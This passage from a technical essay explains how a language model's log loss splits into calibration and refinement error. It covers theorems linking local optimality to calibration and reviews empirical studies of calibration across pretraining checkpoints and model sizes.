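| C | 0.98 or 0.02 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.799 | 0.500 | 0.298 | 0.18 |

(The parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.)

Between A and B the loss fell by 0.148 nats and calibration worsened. Learning to separate the two types of question lowered the loss by 0.193 nats, and overconfidence raised it by 0.044. If the model stated any probability between 0.8 and about 0.96 for the first type, and one minus that probability for the second, its loss would still be lower than A's and its calibration worse.

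From B to C the model learned nothing new, and the entire rise in loss is calibration error. C's loss is even higher than A's, although C's top answer is right 80% of the time and A is guessing. The Brier score ranks C as better than A (0.192 versus 0.250) because it penalizes extreme mistakes less severely. Bröcker points out that no general rule determines how a proper score will rank uncalibrated forecasts, since one forecaster's poor calibration may or may not outweigh another's poor resolution.

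ECE and the calibration error in the log loss can also rank checkpoints differently. A hypothetical underconfident checkpoint that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 for the same two types would have an ECE of 0.20, slightly worse than C's 0.18. But its calibration error would be only 0.092 nats, less than a third of C's, because log loss penalizes near-certain predictions that turn out wrong much more than overly cautious ones.

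### The most that post-processing can save

Grouping identical predictions works for the three checkpoints because each of them states at most two different numbers. It fails for a real language model, which almost never gives exactly the same distribution over its vocabulary twice. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, prove an equivalent definition that needs no groups. Write L(f) for the expected loss of a model f, and let g be any function that takes in a prediction and returns a new one. Then

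refinement error = min over g of L(g(f)),

calibration error = L(f) − min over g of L(g(f)).

Calibration error is therefore the most that the loss could fall if someone rewrote the model's predictions without looking at the inputs. (Błasiok and colleagues had already shown for two outcomes that a model is perfectly calibrated if no such rewriting lowers its loss.)

For checkpoint B, the best function changes 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2, which lowers the loss from 0.545 to 0.500. For C, it changes 0.98 to 0.8 and 0.02 to 0.2, which also lowers the loss to 0.500. No function can lower the loss for A, because A predicts 0.5 for every question. Any function of that prediction must return the same number for every question, and 0.5 is already the best one.

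Temperature scaling happens to find the best function here. A temperature of 1.58 turns B's predictions into 0.8 and 0.2, and a temperature of 2.81 does the same for C. Berta and colleagues prove that a single rescaling is also enough for a linear classifier when the two classes are equally common and their features follow normal distributions with the same spread and opposite means. In that setting, refinement error depends only on the direction of the classifier's weights, while calibration error also depends on their length. The two errors need not reach their minimums at the same time. Berta and colleagues trained an image classifier in which the minimums came at different epochs, so they propose choosing checkpoints by refinement error and recalibrating afterward.

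The definition also lets an evaluator estimate calibration error by fitting a recalibration function on held-out data and measuring how far the loss falls. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* had earlier described the reliability term as the score before recalibration minus the score after it. One advantage is that the terms of the decomposition always add up to the total score, which isn't true when an evaluator sorts continuous predictions into bins and uses the bin averages.

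The estimate depends on which recalibration functions the evaluator tries. Temperature scaling can miss errors that a more flexible function would correct, so the evaluator counts some calibration error as refinement error. A very flexible function can overfit a small held-out set and make the calibration error look too large. Testing the fitted function on fresh data guards against this.

Recalibrating pretrained language models reduces their loss very little. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) recalibrated 45 checkpoints from the Pythia, DataDecide, Qwen and Delphi families and found that held-out log loss fell by less than 0.34%. As far as this recalibration could detect, almost all of the loss was refinement error.

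Calibration error can make up a larger share of the loss in other settings. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) separated the calibration term from the rest of the Brier score for seven image classifiers, testing each class separately. On average, the calibration term made up about 8% of the score on CIFAR-10, which has ten image categories, and 12% on CIFAR-100.

Resin's main result is a warning against looking at calibration error alone. One of the recalibration methods in the study, histogram binning, replaces every prediction in a bin with the frequency observed in that bin. An earlier paper had rated a version of it best by a calibration metric, without reporting accuracy or a proper score. Resin's averages for CIFAR-100 show what the metric missed:

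| Method | Calibration term (×100) | Brier score (×100) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recalibration | 0.039 | 0.327 | 77.5% |
| Histogram binning, without rescaling probabilities to sum to 1 | 0.003 | 0.865 | 48.3% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression, with rescaling | 0.033 | 0.320 | 77.3% |

Histogram binning nearly eliminated the calibration term but more than doubled the Brier score. It gives many different predictions the same value, which discards information that helped distinguish the classes. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve that maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies. Resin's smoothed version, which keeps nearby predictions distinct, improved calibration only slightly but also improved the overall score.

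### Why the loss curve hides calibration

A calibration error of only 0.34% of the loss can correspond to a noticeable gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model's loss is 2.5 nats per token, 0.34% is 0.0085 nats. That is roughly the added loss if, in every prediction, the model assigns 85% probability to an outcome that occurs 80% of the time.

The cost is so small because it grows with the square of the gap. At the true rate c, the slope of the expected loss is zero, so a small step away from c costs almost nothing. What matters is how sharply the loss curves upward. The second derivative of −c ln p − (1 − c) ln(1 − p) with respect to p is

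c/p² + (1 − c)/(1 − p)²,

which equals 1/(c(1 − c)) at p = c. For a small gap δ between the stated probability and the true rate, the cost is half the second derivative times the gap squared:

KL ≈ δ² / (2c(1 − c)).

With a true rate of 80%, this is δ²/0.32. A one-point gap costs 0.0001/0.32, or about 0.0003 nats.

| Stated when the true rate is 80% | Approximate cost (nats) | Exact cost (nats) |
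| --- | --- | --- |
| 81% | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 82% | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 85% | 0.0078 | 0.0090 |
| 90% | 0.0313 | 0.0444 |

For small calibration gaps, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) can't be right to describe the absolute gap as a linear approximation to the divergence. The quadratic approximation starts to understate the loss from overconfidence as the stated probability approaches 1, so a gap ten times as large adds more than a hundred times as much loss there.

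Random variation in the loss easily hides contributions this small. When a model assigns 80% probability to its answers and is right 80% of the time, its loss is 0.22 nats on the questions it gets right and 1.61 on those it gets wrong, a standard deviation of 0.55. It would have to answer about three million questions to bring the standard error of its average loss down to 0.0003 nats. Counting correct answers takes far fewer questions, since 1,600 are enough to bring the standard error of the observed frequency down to one percentage point. Scoring two checkpoints on the same questions removes much of the noise in the loss, but the points on a training curve come from different batches of text.

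Even a noiseless loss curve would show only the sum of the two errors. If the loss falls by 0.01 nats, the model may have become better calibrated, or it may have learned something that lowered the loss by 0.03 nats while growing overconfidence raised it by 0.02.

### What a low loss does guarantee

A sufficiently low loss does rule out bad calibration. The link is Pinsker's inequality, which Beretta, Cesari and Colomboni (2026), in *Generalized Pinsker Inequality for Bregman Divergences of Negative Tsallis Entropies*, describe as the sharp conversion from excess log loss to total variation. The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality states that

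total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

Suppose a model's expected loss is d nats above the lowest possible loss, which is the entropy of the text given the context. Then d is the average KL divergence between the true next-token distribution and the model's. In any one context, the probability that the model gives its top token can be wrong by at most the total variation, and so by at most √(KL/2). The average of these square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, which is √(d/2). ECE then groups the predictions by confidence, which lets errors cancel but can't make them larger. Leaving sampling noise aside,

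top-prediction ECE ≤ √(d/2).

The square root makes the guarantee weak at any realistic distance from the lowest possible loss. A model 0.02 nats above the minimum could have an ECE of 0.10, and guaranteeing an ECE of at most 0.01 would require a loss within 0.0002 nats of the minimum.

The actual ECE is often far below the bound. Checkpoint A is 0.193 nats above the lowest possible loss, so the bound allows an ECE of 0.31, yet A is perfectly calibrated. All of its excess loss comes from information it failed to use, but the bound is computed as if that loss could be miscalibration. The bound also assumes the worst case, a true rate near 50%, where a given gap adds the least loss. The same small gap adds about five times as much loss at 95%. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined version of Pinsker's inequality that accounts for this difference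 at small probabilities.

A more basic obstacle is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss for natural text. A model's loss gives only an upper limit on the text's entropy, since a better model might predict the text better. Claude Shannon, who had people guess the next letter of English texts, thought that the entropy per character leveled off after about 100 characters of context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) repeated the experiment with four language models on web text. The loss per character was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context. They consider this consistent with a conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero, although poetry seemed to approach a plateau.

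Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats per byte for the minimum loss in order to study how far models are above it. In English text, a byte is usually one character and a token is four or five characters, so the range is about 0.3 nats per token wide. That much uncertainty in d is enough by itself to move the bound on ECE from 0 to 0.39.

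## When does minimizing the loss produce a calibrated model?

Minimizing a proper loss can produce a badly calibrated model even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is the softmax for two outcomes. Logistic regression isn't well calibrated in general, although the user guide for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, describes its version as well calibrated by default because it directly optimizes log loss.

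### A counterexample

Each case in the counterexample has one feature, x, and a label of 0 or 1. The two labels are equally common. For label 0, x is uniform between −3 and 1, and for label 1 it is uniform between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 therefore rises in steps, from 0 when x is below −1, to 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, to 1 when x is above 1.

Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. Solving for the lowest expected log loss gives approximately σ(1.45x):

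| x | Predicted probability of label 1 | True probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 |

When the model predicts 0.79, the label is 1 only half the time, and when it predicts 0.83, the label is always 1. The model's ECE is about 0.12. More data wouldn't help, because this is already the best curve for the whole distribution. Temperature scaling wouldn't help either, because it only changes the slope, and 1.45 is already the best slope.

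A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, and logistic regression could produce it by setting the weight on x to zero. But the constant has a loss of 0.69 nats, while the S-shaped curve has a loss of 0.42 nats. Training that started from the constant would move away from perfect calibration, because separating the labels lowers the loss more than the miscalibration raises it.

If we replaced the curve's predictions below 0.19 with 0, those above 0.81 with 1, and the rest with 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.35 and the predictions would be perfectly calibrated. Logistic regression can't make this correction because no choice of weights turns its curve into a step function.

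### Calibration as local optimality

Błasiok and colleagues generalize this observation. For any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its predictions lowers its expected loss.

To prove this, first suppose that f is calibrated, and take all the cases where it predicts v. The outcome happens in a fraction v of them. Because the loss is proper, no other prediction, including κ(v), has a lower expected loss on these cases. This is true for every v, so κ can't lower the average loss.

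Suppose that f is not calibrated. Let κ(v) be the share of cases with prediction v in which the outcome happens. Because the loss is strictly proper, replacing each prediction v with κ(v) lowers the average loss for the cases where κ(v) differs from v and leaves it unchanged for the rest. The overall average loss therefore falls.

This condition is a kind of local optimality, and a model can meet it with a loss far above the lowest possible. For example, a decision tree sorts cases into groups with a series of tests, then gives each group a probability. Changing those probabilities produces another tree with the same tests, so a tree whose probabilities minimize the expected loss is calibrated, however uninformative its tests are. A zero gradient is not enough to meet the condition. The logistic regression in the counterexample has a zero gradient with respect to its weights, but adjusting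 its predictions could still lower its loss.

### From loss to calibration error

Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, and they can't easily compute functions with sudden jumps. Błasiok and colleagues therefore prove a version for gradual corrections, which replace each prediction v with v + η(v), where η may not change faster than v does. The *post-processing gap* is the most that a correction of this kind could lower the expected loss. For the squared loss,

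smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smCE,

where smCE is the smooth calibration error. To see why the first inequality holds, take the weight function η that gives the smooth calibration error, and write β for smCE, so that E[(y − f) × η(f)] = β. Add β × η(f) to every prediction. The squared loss becomes

E[(y − f − βη)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2β² + β² × E[η²].

Since η lies between −1 and 1, the last term is at most β², so the loss falls by at least β². Clipping predictions to the range from 0 to 1 can only lower the loss further. For the second inequality, any allowed correction η lowers the loss by 2 × E[(y − f)η] − E[η²], which is at most 2 × smCE.

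Neither constant can be improved. A model that gives heads a 60% chance on a fair coin has a smooth calibration error of 0.10 and a gap of 0.01, which is exactly the square of the error. The earlier example with forecasts of 49% and 51% is close to the other extreme. The best gradual correction changes the forecasts to 48% and 52%, which lowers the squared loss from 0.2401 to 0.2304. This gap of 0.0097 is nearly twice the smooth calibration error of 0.0049.

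For log loss, the correction has to apply to the logits. Suppose a model is almost certain of answers that are right 90% of the time. As its predictions approach 0 and 1, its smooth calibration error approaches 0.05, but its log loss grows without limit, and so does the amount that a correction to its probabilities could save. Błasiok and colleagues instead allow each logit to move by at most 4, with the size of the move changing no faster than the logit. The gap is then between 2 × smCE² and 4 × smCE, where smCE is now a version computed from the logits. This version is never smaller than the ordinary smooth calibration error, so

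smCE ≤ √(gap/2).

The formula has the same form as the Pinsker bound, but it is much more useful because it doesn't depend on the unknown lowest possible loss. An evaluator can estimate the post-processing gap from held-out data. If no gradual correction can reduce the loss by more than 0.0002 nats, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

### Why deep networks might meet the condition

Logistic regression can't compute a corrected version of its own output, but a deep network can usually do so with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why many modern networks are calibrated. If a simple correction would noticeably lower a leading model's test loss, its developers could have found it by adding layers and retraining.

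They can prove a version of this for an idealized kind of training. Suppose training finds the network with the lowest value of

expected loss + λ × complexity,

and that adding a gradual correction raises the network's complexity by at most 1. If the gap were larger than λ, a correction could lower the loss by more than λ while raising the penalty by at most λ. The network would then not have been the minimum. The gap is therefore at most λ, and for the squared loss the smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

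Actual training doesn't find the global minimum and usually has no explicit penalty of this kind. Some researchers think that gradient descent favors simple networks as if there were such a penalty, but its exact form is unknown. Błasiok and colleagues also conjecture, more directly, that changing a deep network to compute κ(f) instead of f may be an easy update for gradient descent, which would then have made it by the end of training. They call this informal and speculative. They have no complete proof that ordinary training produces a calibrated network, and they point out that such a proof would have to define which networks, training procedures and data count as ordinary.

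*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a proof. It shows that the network with the lowest squared loss among all networks of size n is multicalibrated for all but a limited number of values of n. Roughly, if a small network could detect an error in the best network of size n, a slightly larger network could correct that error and lower the loss. The loss can't fall below zero, so this can happen at only a limited number of sizes. The theorem is about global minimums, which gradient descent may not find.

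### The slope of a language model's loss

Kalai and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a language model's probabilities for whole texts. Let A be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. (They set the threshold at one divided by the number of plausible but wrong texts.) Write q for the share of the model's own output that falls in A, and p for the share of real text that does. Their measure of miscalibration is

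δ = |q − p|.

Now multiply the model's probability for every text in A by a positive number s, and rescale so that all the probabilities still add up to 1. The rescaling divides everything by 1 + (s − 1)q, so the new loss is

L(s) = L(1) − p ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)q).

At s = 1, the slope of this function is q − p, so δ is the absolute value of the slope. If 30% of the model's output is in A but 40% of real text is, the slope is −0.1, and raising s slightly would lower the loss. If this rescaling can't lower a model's loss, its δ must be zero.

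The best choice of s in this example is 1.56, which would lower the loss by 0.023 nats per text, or about 0.00002 nats per token in a text of 1,000 tokens. A ten-point calibration error at the level of whole texts can therefore have almost no effect on the training loss, so it is less clear that training will remove it.

A small δ is also a weak guarantee of calibration. Kalai and colleagues note that δ measures calibration at only one threshold, while ECE covers the whole range of confidence. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero, because none of its probabilities exceed the threshold.

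Token-level calibration can be just as uninformative. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) give the example of old trigram models, which predict each word from only the previous two. These models are naturally calibrated on the next word, yet mostly generate gibberish. A trigram model is essentially a table of frequencies, so, like a decision tree, it can incorporate any correction to its predictions. Kalai and Vempala argue that calibration should instead apply to the pieces of information in a text.

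Even calibration of this kind doesn't make a model truthful. Kalai and Vempala prove that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model must invent arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

### Calibration over classes of answers

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the theory of local optimality to answers grouped by meaning. Their theorem holds for any rule that sorts answers into classes. The model's prediction is the class with the highest total probability, and its confidence is that probability.

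Nakkiran and colleagues consider corrections that multiply the probability of every answer in the top class by a factor e^τ, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. τ can depend only on the model's confidence. Lowering every 70% confidence to 60%, as in the earlier example, is one such correction. They prove that the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no such correction lowers the model's loss on that set.

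The proof is another calculation of slopes. As a correction begins to take effect, the loss changes at a rate of

E[τ(confidence) × (confidence − correct)],

where "correct" is 1 if the top class is right and 0 otherwise. This is zero for every possible τ exactly when accuracy matches confidence at every confidence level. Log loss is a convex function of the logits, so if the slope is zero for every correction, none of them can lower the loss. The paper also proves an approximate version, in which a nearly calibrated model is nearly optimal and vice versa.

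A language model would have to make these corrections one token at a time, which is harder than changing a single output. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 0.70 to answers that mean "Canberra", but it is right on only 60% of the questions where it has this confidence. To lower its confidence to 0.60, it should multiply the probability of every Canberra answer by 0.643. Some of those answers begin with "Canberra" and others with "The capital is", and many wrong answers also begin with "The". Nakkiran and colleagues show that the probability of each possible next token should be multiplied by

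1 + (e^τ − 1) × g,

and then rescaled. Here g is the probability that the finished answer will be in the top class if the model writes that token next. With some invented probabilities for the first token, the correction looks like this:

| First token | Original probability | g | Factor | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Canberra" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| "Sydney" | 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
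| "The" | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the model starts with "The", applying the same rule to later tokens lowers the chance of ending with Canberra from 0.7 to 0.6. The total probability of Canberra is then 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.60, as intended.

The arithmetic is simple, but before the network writes anything, it must represent its overall confidence of 0.70 to choose τ, and it must be able to estimate g for each token. It can do this without knowing the capital of Australia, because it only needs to predict what it is likely to answer.

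Nakkiran and colleagues therefore conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. They prove that calibration is equivalent to local optimality, and that a small circuit can make the corrections if it has access to the model's confidence and the values of g. But they assume without proof that pretraining finds every correction that is easy for the model to learn.

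### Testing the theory on base models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, among others, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions:

- **GSM8K:** grade-school math word problems.
- **OpenMathInstruct-2:** mostly competition-level math problems.
- **TriviaQA:** trivia questions.
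- **SimpleQA:** factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic calibration with the 50-sample protocol described earlier. The models answered in a word or short phrase, in a full sentence or, on the math sets, after reasoning step by step. Some models reasoned even when asked for a short answer, so on the math sets the researchers excluded "short" answers that were too long.

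Nearly all the base models, small and large, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in short answers or full sentences. The result for full sentences is more surprising because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, and pretraining never explicitly rewards it for getting the total probability of those phrasings right.

Base models that reasoned step by step on the math problems were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct, but it often made up only a modest share of the samples. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers, the model's confidence is 60% even though its most common answer is correct. The same models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer immediately, so the underconfidence isn't explained by the problems being mathematical.

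The theory's explanation is that the model could lower the loss by giving more probability to the most common answer, but only if it knew which answer that was before working through the problem. Reasoning is useful because the model can't get the answer immediately.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) finds that in models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters trained with log loss, entropy over long generations doesn't match loss on human text. The paper's proposed correction requires predicting how much entropy the rest of the text will have. As with step-by-step reasoning, this correction may be hard to learn because it depends on text the model hasn't written yet.

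### Predicting calibration without an answer key

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their proposed mechanism more directly, by measuring how easily a model can learn to predict its own answers. They used LoRA, a method that freezes a network and trains a small set of additional weights. Their procedure on GSM8K was as follows:

1. Sample 50 answers to each question from the base model, and reduce each one to its final answer.
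2. Train a small LoRA adapter (of rank 8) to produce those final answers immediately, given only the question.
3. On questions held out from this training, measure the KL divergence between the base model's distribution of final answers and the adapter's.

The last step is easy because the divergence equals the adapter's log loss on the sampled answers minus the entropy of the base model's answers. If the loss is 1.3 nats per answer and the entropy is 1.2, the divergence is 0.1 nats. For a model that reasons step by step, the adapter has to predict the final answer without generating the reasoning first.

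None of these steps requires the correct answers. The adapter learns to reproduce the base model's behavior, including its mistakes, so a developer could use it to predict calibration on unlabeled questions.

The researchers trained adapters for five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, with all three answer styles. Models whose answers were easy to predict had low calibration error. The divergence and the calibration error were both high for the step-by-step configurations and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

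This agrees with the theory, but 15 configurations from one model family on one dataset are limited evidence. Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between step-by-step reasoning and direct answers, which differ in more than predictability. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are especially informative because the probe detected a calibration problem that didn't involve step-by-step reasoning.

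### Where the argument stops

All these theorems relate loss to calibration on the same distribution, but a developer trains on a finite sample. A network that memorizes its training set can be 100% confident and 100% correct there, with no calibration error, and still be overconfident on new questions. For yes-or-no predictions, *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) bounds the smooth calibration error on the whole distribution by its value on the training set plus a generalization gap, which shrinks with more data and grows with the complexity of the model class.

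*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and Lucas, 2022) reports a similar pattern in experiments. Deep networks were typically calibrated on their training data, and their calibration differed between training and test data by no more than their error rates did. This suggests that more data, or anything else that narrows the gap in error rates, should also improve calibration.

Limited data can cause overconfidence in simple models as well as large networks. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves this for logistic regression without regularization, even when the data follow a logistic curve. The fitted model is overconfident at every probability between 0.5 and 1. With d features and n examples, the error is of order d/n, so it disappears as the data grow.

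Nakkiran and colleagues think that differences in training practice explain why base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers. Language model developers watch the held-out loss and stop training before it starts to rise, whereas image classifier developers care mainly about the error rate and often keep training while the test loss gets worse. The resulting classifiers may be far from locally optimal on new data.

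The theory also requires the training data to cover the questions used in the evaluation. A model can be calibrated on the training text overall but not on each subject, since overconfidence on one subject can cancel underconfidence on another. To be calibrated on each subject, the model must have no easy way to lower its loss on any of them, which means it must be able to tell them apart. It plausibly can for the four test sets, since trivia questions look nothing like math problems. Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect the same calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it isn't representative of the training text. That exception is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because without a clear criterion for coverage, someone could explain away almost any miscalibrated test set as poorly covered.

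The prediction also covers only the model's confidence in its top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers together would require a much larger family of corrections, which Nakkiran and colleagues consider too large for a model to learn from a realistic amount of data.

Finally, the argument applies only to proper losses, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training on preferences or rewards. In one model family that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, a model trained on preferences was much less calibrated than its predecessors. The theory is consistent with this result but doesn't predict it, and it would also be consistent with a well-calibrated model trained with reinforcement learning.

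## Does calibration improve as pretraining goes on and models grow?

A model is calibrated when no simple correction to its predictions would lower the loss. The theory doesn't predict how early in training a model becomes calibrated, or whether calibration keeps improving as the loss falls further. To find out, researchers have measured calibration at successive checkpoints of the same run and compared finished models of different sizes. The results depend heavily on which kind of calibration they measured.

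### Next-token calibration levels off early

The Pythia models suit this question because their developers released 154 checkpoints for each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained all eight models on the Pile, a large English corpus, with the text in the same order. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked the calibration of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from step 256 to step 143,000, the last, in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. At each checkpoint, they took 100,000 samples from the parts of the Pile reserved for evaluation, picked a random position in each, and compared the model's top prediction with the actual next token.

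Accuracy and calibration both improved clearly very early in training. After that, the ECE stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so the model was well calibrated long before it had done most of its learning. This suggests that nearly all of the later fall in loss came from refinement. The noise floor of the ECE is about 0.003 on a sample of this size, so very small improvements in calibration could have gone undetected.

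A low ECE at the start of training means little. An untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly over about 50,000 tokens, so its confidence, accuracy and ECE are all close to zero. The ECE must have risen during the first few hundred steps before it could fall.

Training made more of a difference when Zhu and colleagues tested only the first token of names and other entities in Wikipedia text. Checkpoints from before step 1,000 predicted almost none of these tokens correctly at any level of confidence.

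In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that ECE fell as they pretrained 12-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in artificial text. Each sentence in the text starts as a single symbol, which five rounds of rewriting rules expand into a string. Each round uses one of two sets of rules, so there are 32 possible grammars. For some models, half of the training sentences began with labels that identified the rules used to produce them. On test sentences without labels, loss fell along with ECE, and training with labels made no significant difference to either.

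The labels did change what the models could do. Given the first five symbols of a sentence, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while the model trained with all five labels never did. Yet their losses at that point in the sentence were 0.8867 and 0.8866. Two models can have the same loss and similar calibration on the next token but produce very different text.

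### Better calibration without better answers

Zhu and colleagues also tested the Pythia checkpoints on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy barely rose above the 25% expected from guessing, but the ECE kept falling as training went on.

A model's ECE can fall without any improvement in accuracy. If a model is right 26% of the time regardless of its confidence, its ECE is roughly its average confidence minus 0.26, so lowering the average confidence from 0.40 to 0.30 would cut the ECE from 0.14 to 0.04. Something like this happened when Zhu and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes. All of them scored near chance, but the larger ones had confidences in a narrower and lower range. Zhu and colleagues think the larger models may be more aware of their own limits. A more modest reading is that these models gave similar probabilities to options they couldn't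 distinguish, much as the base-rate forecaster gives the same chance of rain every day.

At the final checkpoint, the ECE on MMLU rose again. Zhu and colleagues hypothesize that overfitting caused the rise. It would be surprising if repeated text were to blame, since this model went through the Pile only about once. One checkpoint isn't enough to tell a trend from a fluctuation. They tested no checkpoints between steps 128,000 and 143,000, but Pythia has one every 1,000 steps, so it would be easy to check whether the rise was gradual.

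### A run in which calibration got worse

*Phases of Uncertainty* (Durai, 2025) reports that calibration worsened during training. Durai trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for 3,000 steps on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and repeated the run with five random seeds. The test text came from WikiText-2 and AG News, a set of news articles.

| Steps | Predictive entropy (nats) | ECE on Wikipedia text | ECE on news text |
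| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 to 1,500 | 1.354 | 0.0049 | 0.033 |
| 1,550 to 2,900 | 1.302 | 0.0058 | 0.040 |
| 2,950 to 3,000 | 1.296 | 0.0057 | 0.040 |

In all five runs, the model became more confident (its entropy fell) while its calibration worsened. Durai concludes that the final checkpoint isn't always the most reliable.

On Wikipedia text, the ECE rose by only 0.0009, less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to support a firm conclusion. WikiText-2's validation set has about 250,000 tokens. With that many predictions in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.002 from sampling noise alone. Durai reports a p-value of 0.00002, but the test treats checkpoints as independent observations, and neighboring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model. The agreement between seeds doesn't rule out sampling noise either, because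 Durai scored all five on the same text.

The entropy of 1.35 nats is also oddly low. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a fully calibrated model has only refinement error, so its loss equals its average predictive entropy. Durai's models have an ECE near 0.005, so we'd expect their loss to be close to their entropy, at around 1.35 nats. A small GPT-2 usually has a loss of about 3 nats on Wikipedia text.

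One possible explanation is padding, the filler tokens that bring short passages up to a fixed length. A model predicts these almost perfectly, so counting them would lower both the entropy and the ECE. If 55% of the positions were padding and the rest had an entropy of 3 nats, the average entropy would be 1.35 nats. Durai doesn't mention padding, so this is only a guess.

These runs are also poor evidence about pretraining because they seem to have been fine-tuning. An untrained GPT-2 has an entropy of about 10.8 nats, but the average over the first 1,500 steps was 1.354, close to the final value, which suggests that the runs started from GPT-2's published weights. WikiText-2 also has only about two million words. Even at 4,096 tokens per step, 3,000 steps would go through it about five times, and repeated data can cause overconfidence.

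The rise on news text, from 0.033 to 0.040, is larger and more believable, because a model that keeps training on a few Wikipedia articles may well become overconfident about other kinds of writing. But the rise is weak evidence about how calibration changes in a run that goes through a broad corpus once.

### Keeping up with new knowledge

A model that is still learning has to keep changing its confidence to stay calibrated. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested checkpoints of two Olmo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and of Marin 8B. The smaller Olmo model answered 51.9% of TriviaQA questions correctly after 0.59 trillion tokens of pretraining and 65.6% after 5.93 trillion. To stay calibrated over that period, it needed to raise its average confidence by nearly 14 percentage points.

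Between 40% of the way through pretraining and the end, the model went from wrong to right on 527 of 4,960 questions and from right to wrong on 226.

Wang and colleagues measured confidence as the total probability of answers with the same meaning. They generated answers with beam search rather than sampling, keeping the ten most probable continuations at each step. They fitted a correction curve to the confidences of early checkpoints, from the first 30% of pretraining for the Olmo models. Applying this curve to later checkpoints made their ECE negligible. The relationship between confidence and accuracy had evidently changed very little, even though the models had learned a great deal in between.

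A model can be well calibrated on average even if its confidence is only weakly related to whether it knows a particular fact. Wang and colleagues examined questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. If confidence closely tracked knowledge, the checkpoint with the right answer would nearly always be more confident. On TriviaQA, this was true about 65% of the time for the smaller Olmo model, 63% for Marin and 68% for the larger Olmo model, compared with 50% by chance. These figures give equal weight to questions gained and lost between checkpoints.

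Part of the reason is that some questions are easy and others are hard for every checkpoint. To show how much this alone can explain, Wang and colleagues reused an early checkpoint's confidences, unchanged, for the answers of later checkpoints. They then compared every correct answer with every incorrect one. For the smaller Olmo model, the correct answer had the higher confidence in 83% of these pairs, compared with 88% when they used the later checkpoints' own confidences. A model's confidence can therefore appear to track what that particular model knows when it mostly reflects how obscure the question is.

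### Does size help?

Model size makes little difference to calibration on next-token prediction. Zhu and colleagues found an ECE below 0.1 for all eight Pythia models, with only a minor gap between the smallest and the largest.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured calibration more finely. They adjusted only the top token's probability, using a two-parameter curve, and rescaled the other probabilities so that the total stayed at one. They fitted the curve on half of 96 recent web texts, measured how much it lowered the loss on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The last column below converts each reduction in loss into the gap between confidence and accuracy that would raise the loss by the same amount if the top token were right half the time.

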